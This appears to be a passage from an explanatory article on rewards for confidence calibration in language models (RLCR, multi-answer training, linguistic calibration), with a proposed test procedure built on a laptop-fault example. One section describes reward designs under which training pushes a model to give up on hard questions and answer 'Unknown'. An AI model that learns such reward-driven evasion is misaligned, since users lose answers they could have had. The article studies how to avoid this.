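| Overheating, at 25% | 0.0625 |
| Battery, at 90% | −0.18 |

A model earns the highest reward by giving the most likely answer with its true chance, and Damani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Overstating that chance can reduce its reward more than choosing a less likely cause. For example, a model that names the battery at more than about 60% earns less than one that names overheating at its true chance of 25%.

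The balance between the two parts of the reward matters most for weak guesses. A model can always earn 0 by giving a hopeless answer, such as "Unknown", with a confidence of 0%. If an honest attempt earns less than 0 on average, training favors giving up. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out when this happens:

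| Reward | Average for "battery, at 35%" | Giving up pays if the chance is |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 0.12 | Never |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.11 | Below 50% |
| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | −0.30 | Below about 65% |
| Minus the Brier score, nothing for correctness | −0.23 | Below 100% |

They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on questions with source paragraphs, some of which were missing. With the doubled penalty, accuracy was 10% on the hard questions and 53% on the easy ones, compared with 21% and 63% under a right-or-wrong reward. RLCR's reward caused almost no loss. The doubled penalty's effect varied a lot between datasets, reducing accuracy to nearly zero on one set of math problems and making hardly any difference on another. A developer who increases the penalty to make a model more honest could therefore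 end up with one that no longer names the battery.

RLCR itself worked well on questions like those it was trained on. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions, again with some paragraphs missing, and a model with 7 billion parameters. RLCR had a calibration error of 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for right-or-wrong training, and was almost as accurate (62.1% against 63.0%). Most of the gain came from the reward, because making the right-or-wrong model write out its doubts first reduced its error only to 34 points. On six other sets of questions, RLCR's error rose to 21 points, less than half that of right-or-wrong training but still large.

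Those averages include many questions that the model usually gets right. He and colleagues provide results for harder ones. They used a larger RLCR model as a comparison for their own method, kept only the answers whose stated confidence reached a threshold, and measured how far accuracy fell short of it:

| Questions | Right when the model had to answer | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest math) | 26% | 0 points |
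| AA-Omniscience (facts) | 19% | 27 points |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 9% | 37 points |

The math result is encouraging because the model was right even less often than the battery guess and still didn't overstate its confidence. The factual results are poor. He and colleagues suggest that factual errors more often come from missing knowledge, which makes it harder to separate the questions a model can answer from those it can't. Diagnosing a laptop takes both reasoning and knowledge, so we can't tell from either result how well RLCR would do there.

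The RLCR model also reported all its confidence figures to one decimal place, such as 0.3 or 0.4, so it could not report 35%. If it rounded the battery's probability down and overheating's up, the two would tie at 30%.

### Other ways to reward doubt

Two other groups derived the same reward as RLCR. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, started from the exam rule in which a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. They rescaled the points to keep the penalties bounded, assumed that the model answers only when its confidence reaches *t*, and averaged the result over all thresholds *t* from 0 to 1. They had first tried putting the threshold in the prompt, but the model did not follow it, a problem that He and colleagues later fixed.

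Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, it was about as well calibrated as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. Training can therefore improve a small model's ability to identify its weak guesses without making its answers more accurate.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward on a model that was right about as often as the battery guess. Training raised its accuracy only from 34.5% to 35.8%, but cut its calibration error from 38 points to 5. The share of its wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%. Its Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 35.8% for every answer would have scored 0.23, so the trained model must have tended to give stronger guesses higher confidence than weaker ones.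 This is the best evidence that training can fix overconfidence when most answers are wrong.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. An answer with a 35% chance of being right therefore averages 0.45 points without the marker and 1.225 with it. Using the marker gives a higher average score whenever the chance of being right is below about 57%. Software can use the marker to decide when to look something up, but the marker doesn't distinguish a 5% chance from a 55% chance. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, which still left many errors unmarked.

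*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses a different target, a calibrated probability that software computes from the disagreement among sampled answers. Training rewards the model for stating an uncertainty that matches this probability. The finished model needs only one reply, so it doesn't have to sample several answers for every user. Without the conversion to a calibrated probability, a model that names the battery in 90% of its attempts would learn to state 90%.

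### Multi-answer reinforcement learning

All of these methods score a single answer. Puri and colleagues extended RLCR to a list in March 2026. Their prompt asks for exactly *K* different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward is

reward = (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ) − (1/*K*) × [(*q*₁ − *c*₁)² + … + (*q*ₖ − *c*ₖ)²]

The first part, the set reward, counts the right answers on the list. The second part is the average Brier score of the answers. A list that repeats an answer earns nothing.

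Suppose *K* is 3 and the model lists the battery at 35%, overheating at 25% and faulty memory at 15%. The list contains the true cause 75% of the time, and the average Brier score is 0.18, so the reward averages 0.57. Including overheating adds 0.25 to the set reward, whereas a right-or-wrong reward discourages naming it.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to give three answers on three datasets:

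- DDXPlus, in which each patient's symptoms come with a list of acceptable diagnoses
- a version of HotpotQA with one right answer per question, but with one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it removed
- MBPP, a set of short programming tasks that several different programs can solve

HotpotQA is most similar to the laptop example, where the laptop has one fault and the description is too short to identify it. The table compares the calibrated versions. In the first column, a model trained to give one answer responded to each question three times. In the second, the same model had to list three answers in one reply.

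| | One-answer training, three attempts | One-answer training, asked for a list | Multi-answer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: right answers per set | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Diagnosis: first answer right | 55% | 32% | 43% |
| HotpotQA: right answers per set | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| HotpotQA: first answer right | 17% | 17% | 19% |
| Programming: right answers per set | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
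| Programming: first answer right | 27% | 35% | 48% |

The model trained to give several answers found the most correct answers on all three datasets. It used 510 tokens to give three diagnoses, compared with 1,378 for three separate attempts. When asked for a list of diagnoses, the one-answer model found even fewer correct answers than three separate attempts did.

But the first diagnosis was right less often, 43% of the time instead of 55%. One possible reason is that the set reward ignores order, so a right answer gets the same reward in third place as in first. The drop in accuracy would matter to an owner who will only try one repair. It didn't occur on the other two datasets, so it may depend on the task.

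#### The missing remainder

One sample reply from the trained model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, and another gives 45%, 35% and 20%. Both sets of figures add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of any other answer. A laptop owner who saw figures like these would have no reason to suspect a fault that wasn't on the list.

The totals also look odd because the confidences don't have to add up to 100%. DDXPlus accepts several diagnoses for one patient, and the reward scores each confidence separately. In the second example, nine diagnoses counted as right. They included two of the model's three answers, but not its first choice, pulmonary embolism, to which it gave 45%.

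Puri and colleagues found that the model had a strong tendency to make its confidence figures add up to 100%. This hurt its calibration on HotpotQA, where fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. The total was wrong by 44 points on average. If the model had always claimed 100%, the error would have been more than 70 points, so its totals must sometimes have been lower, but they were still far too high. Its confidence in its first answer was wrong by 31 points, compared with 13 for the one-answer RLCR model.

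The reward does little to correct this. For questions with one right answer, the model loses a separate reward for following the required format if its total exceeds 100%, but not if the total is exactly 100%. If the model raises the laptop figures from 35%, 25% and 15% to 47%, 33% and 20%, its reward of 0.57 falls by less than 0.01. Puri and colleagues had hoped that the model would try other totals during training and earn more reward for them, and they leave ways of encouraging this to future work.

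A more direct remedy would be to score the total as well. The developer could subtract the squared difference between the total and the outcome, which is 1 if the list contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Claiming 100% when the true figure is 75% would then lower the score by another 0.0625 on average, about eight times the existing penalty. This is untested, but it would reward the model more for getting the remainder right.

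*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examines "typed" decision models, newer systems designed to divide 100% of the probability among the options they are given, even if the right answer isn't one of them. A developer who uses such a model for diagnosis would have to add "something else" as an option.

### Rewarding what the reader concludes

A model can also state the right figures in a way that readers misunderstand. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore bases the reward on what a reader would believe after reading the text. It calls a model linguistically calibrated if its text leads readers to make calibrated forecasts. This method compares the reader's forecast with the truth, unlike SelfReflect, which compares a summary with the model's own answers.

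Band and colleagues first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same topic and had a second model combine them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% another, the combined paragraph would include both answers with those percentages. They then trained Llama to imitate the combined paragraphs, which taught it to use phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of".

In the second step, Llama wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. In the laptop example, Llama's average reward would be −1.51 if the reader learned the true chances of all five causes, but −2.43 if the reader became 90% sure of the battery and spread the other 10% evenly over the other causes. Mentioning overheating therefore raises the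 average reward, because the reward is very low when the reader gives the true cause little probability.

The trained model led readers to better calibrated forecasts than models trained only to be factual, and it was at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers. The improvement also carried over to science questions and short biographies, which its training hadn't covered.

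But this method also has trouble with the probability left over for unlisted answers. The simulated reader assigns zero probability to any answer the paragraph doesn't name, and a penalty pushes the probabilities of the named answers to add up to 100%. "Something else" is never the right answer to a trivia question, so the model gets no reward for mentioning it. To teach a model to leave 25% for unlisted causes, a developer would have to include training cases where "none of these" counts as right.

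### Testing the result

Developers rarely publish the figures that would show whether such training has worked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anyone who wants to know how an assistant handles weak guesses will probably have to test it themselves. The procedure below is a proposal based on the methods and mistakes of earlier studies.

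#### Choosing the questions

Most of the questions should be ones where the model's best guess is right 20% to 45% of the time. That rate is measured across a group of similar questions rather than for each question. Removing information is a good way to create such a group, as Damani and colleagues did with their source paragraphs. A developer with repair records could keep only the first sentence of each owner's description and use the confirmed fault as the answer.

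The developer should use a trial batch to find out how often the model is right, then test the model on new cases from the same group. Choosing questions by the model's stated confidence would exclude the worst failures, which are guesses that have a 35% chance of being right but are presented as 90% certain.

The test also needs some easy questions, to show whether the model has learned to add alternatives to every answer. It should also include questions on a subject that wasn't in the training data, because RLCR's calibration error was seven times as large on unfamiliar sets of questions.

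#### Checking the weak guesses separately

Suppose the model gives 100 answers with a stated confidence of 30%. The share that are right has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a well-calibrated model would usually get between 21 and 39 right. A hundred answers can reveal a true rate of 10% or 60%, but not one of 25%. Narrowing the margin to 3 points on either side takes about 900 answers.

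The same check works for the rival answers. About 15% of the causes that the model gives a 15% probability should be right. The developer should also compare accuracy before and after training, separately for easy and hard questions, to make sure the model hasn't learned to give up on the hard ones.

A single average across all questions can hide serious overconfidence in weak guesses:

| Answers | Number | Stated confidence | Right |
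|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 900 | 95% | 95% |
| Weak guesses | 100 | 80% | 35% |

The overall calibration error is only 4.5 points because the weak guesses, which have a calibration error of 45 points, make up just a tenth of the test. An owner with a laptop fault would always be in the second row.

Other averages miss other problems. Band and colleagues note that a model can get a calibration error of zero by always stating its average accuracy. AUROC ignores the size of the stated probabilities. The Brier score detects both problems, but it also depends on how hard the questions are. A perfectly calibrated 35% guess scores 0.2275 on average and a perfectly calibrated 95% answer scores 0.0475, so a worse score on hard questions doesn't prove that the model is worse calibrated on them.

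#### Measuring coverage and the remainder

For each case, the developer records whether the list contained the true cause. If the model lists three causes and assigns a 25% probability to all others, the true cause should be missing from about 25 of 100 lists, give or take about 8. If it is missing from 45, the model has assigned too little probability to unlisted causes, even if its figure for the battery is correct.

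Coverage alone rewards long lists, so the developer should also record how many causes each list contains and how often each listed cause is right. Conformal sets can serve as a comparison because they are built to reach a chosen coverage, and their size shows how long a list has to be to reach it. The developer should merge causes that mean the same thing before counting.

#### Asking readers what they understood

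A model can have a good estimate and choose the wrong words for it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect at choosing words for how likely an outcome was, but averaged only 0.37 on tasks about expressing uncertainty. The paper attributes such failures to translating known numbers into words, not to working out the numbers, so a test of the numbers alone would miss them.

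Each reader should see only one reply, so that comparing versions doesn't reveal the purpose of the test. The developer should first ask readers what they would do next, and then ask which cause is most likely, how likely it is, and how likely it is that the actual cause isn't on the list. The order matters because writing down a probability for every possibility can change how people reason. Readers should give their own numbers instead of choosing between labels such as "likely" and "not likely".

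The developer can then compare readers' estimates with how often the battery was at fault. The spread of the errors matters as well as their average, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew, which isolates the effect of the text. Real owners won't ignore what they know about their laptops, so a second group should read the reply without that instruction.

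Simulated readers cost much less than people, and the two gave similar results in tests by Band and colleagues. But Petridis and colleagues found that language models take probability words to mean higher chances than people do, and that neither using larger models nor asking for an explanation reliably fixed this. Simulated readers are useful for rejecting bad wordings early, especially in replies that contain numbers, but the final test should use people.

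#### Measuring decisions

The last step is to test whether the reply helps people make better choices, which means acting when a 35% chance is good enough and holding back when it isn't. An overall drop in battery sales wouldn't show this, because even randomly placed hedges can make people more careful.

The developer can test this by changing the price. Suppose a working laptop is worth $200 to the owner, and half the readers can buy a battery for $50 and half for $80. For now, they can't test the old one first. At a 35% chance, buying gains $20 on average at the lower price and loses $10 at the higher one. Ideal responses to three kinds of reply would look like this:

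| What the reply conveys | Buys at $50 | Buys at $80 | Average gain per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is certainly at fault | Yes | Yes | $5 |
| The assistant doesn't know | No | No | $0 |
| The battery has a 35% chance | Yes | No | $10 |

Real readers won't respond this neatly, so the developer would count how many buy at each price and calculate the average gain from those counts. If a new wording reduces purchases equally at both prices, it has made readers more cautious without helping them judge how good the guess is. A second round should let readers pay to test the old battery or check for heat first, because a good reply would recommend those steps. It should also include laptops whose batteries have a 90% chance of being at fault. Most readers should buy a new battery for those laptops at either price, and if they don't, the assistant's doubts about other laptops have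 made them distrust its strong answers too.
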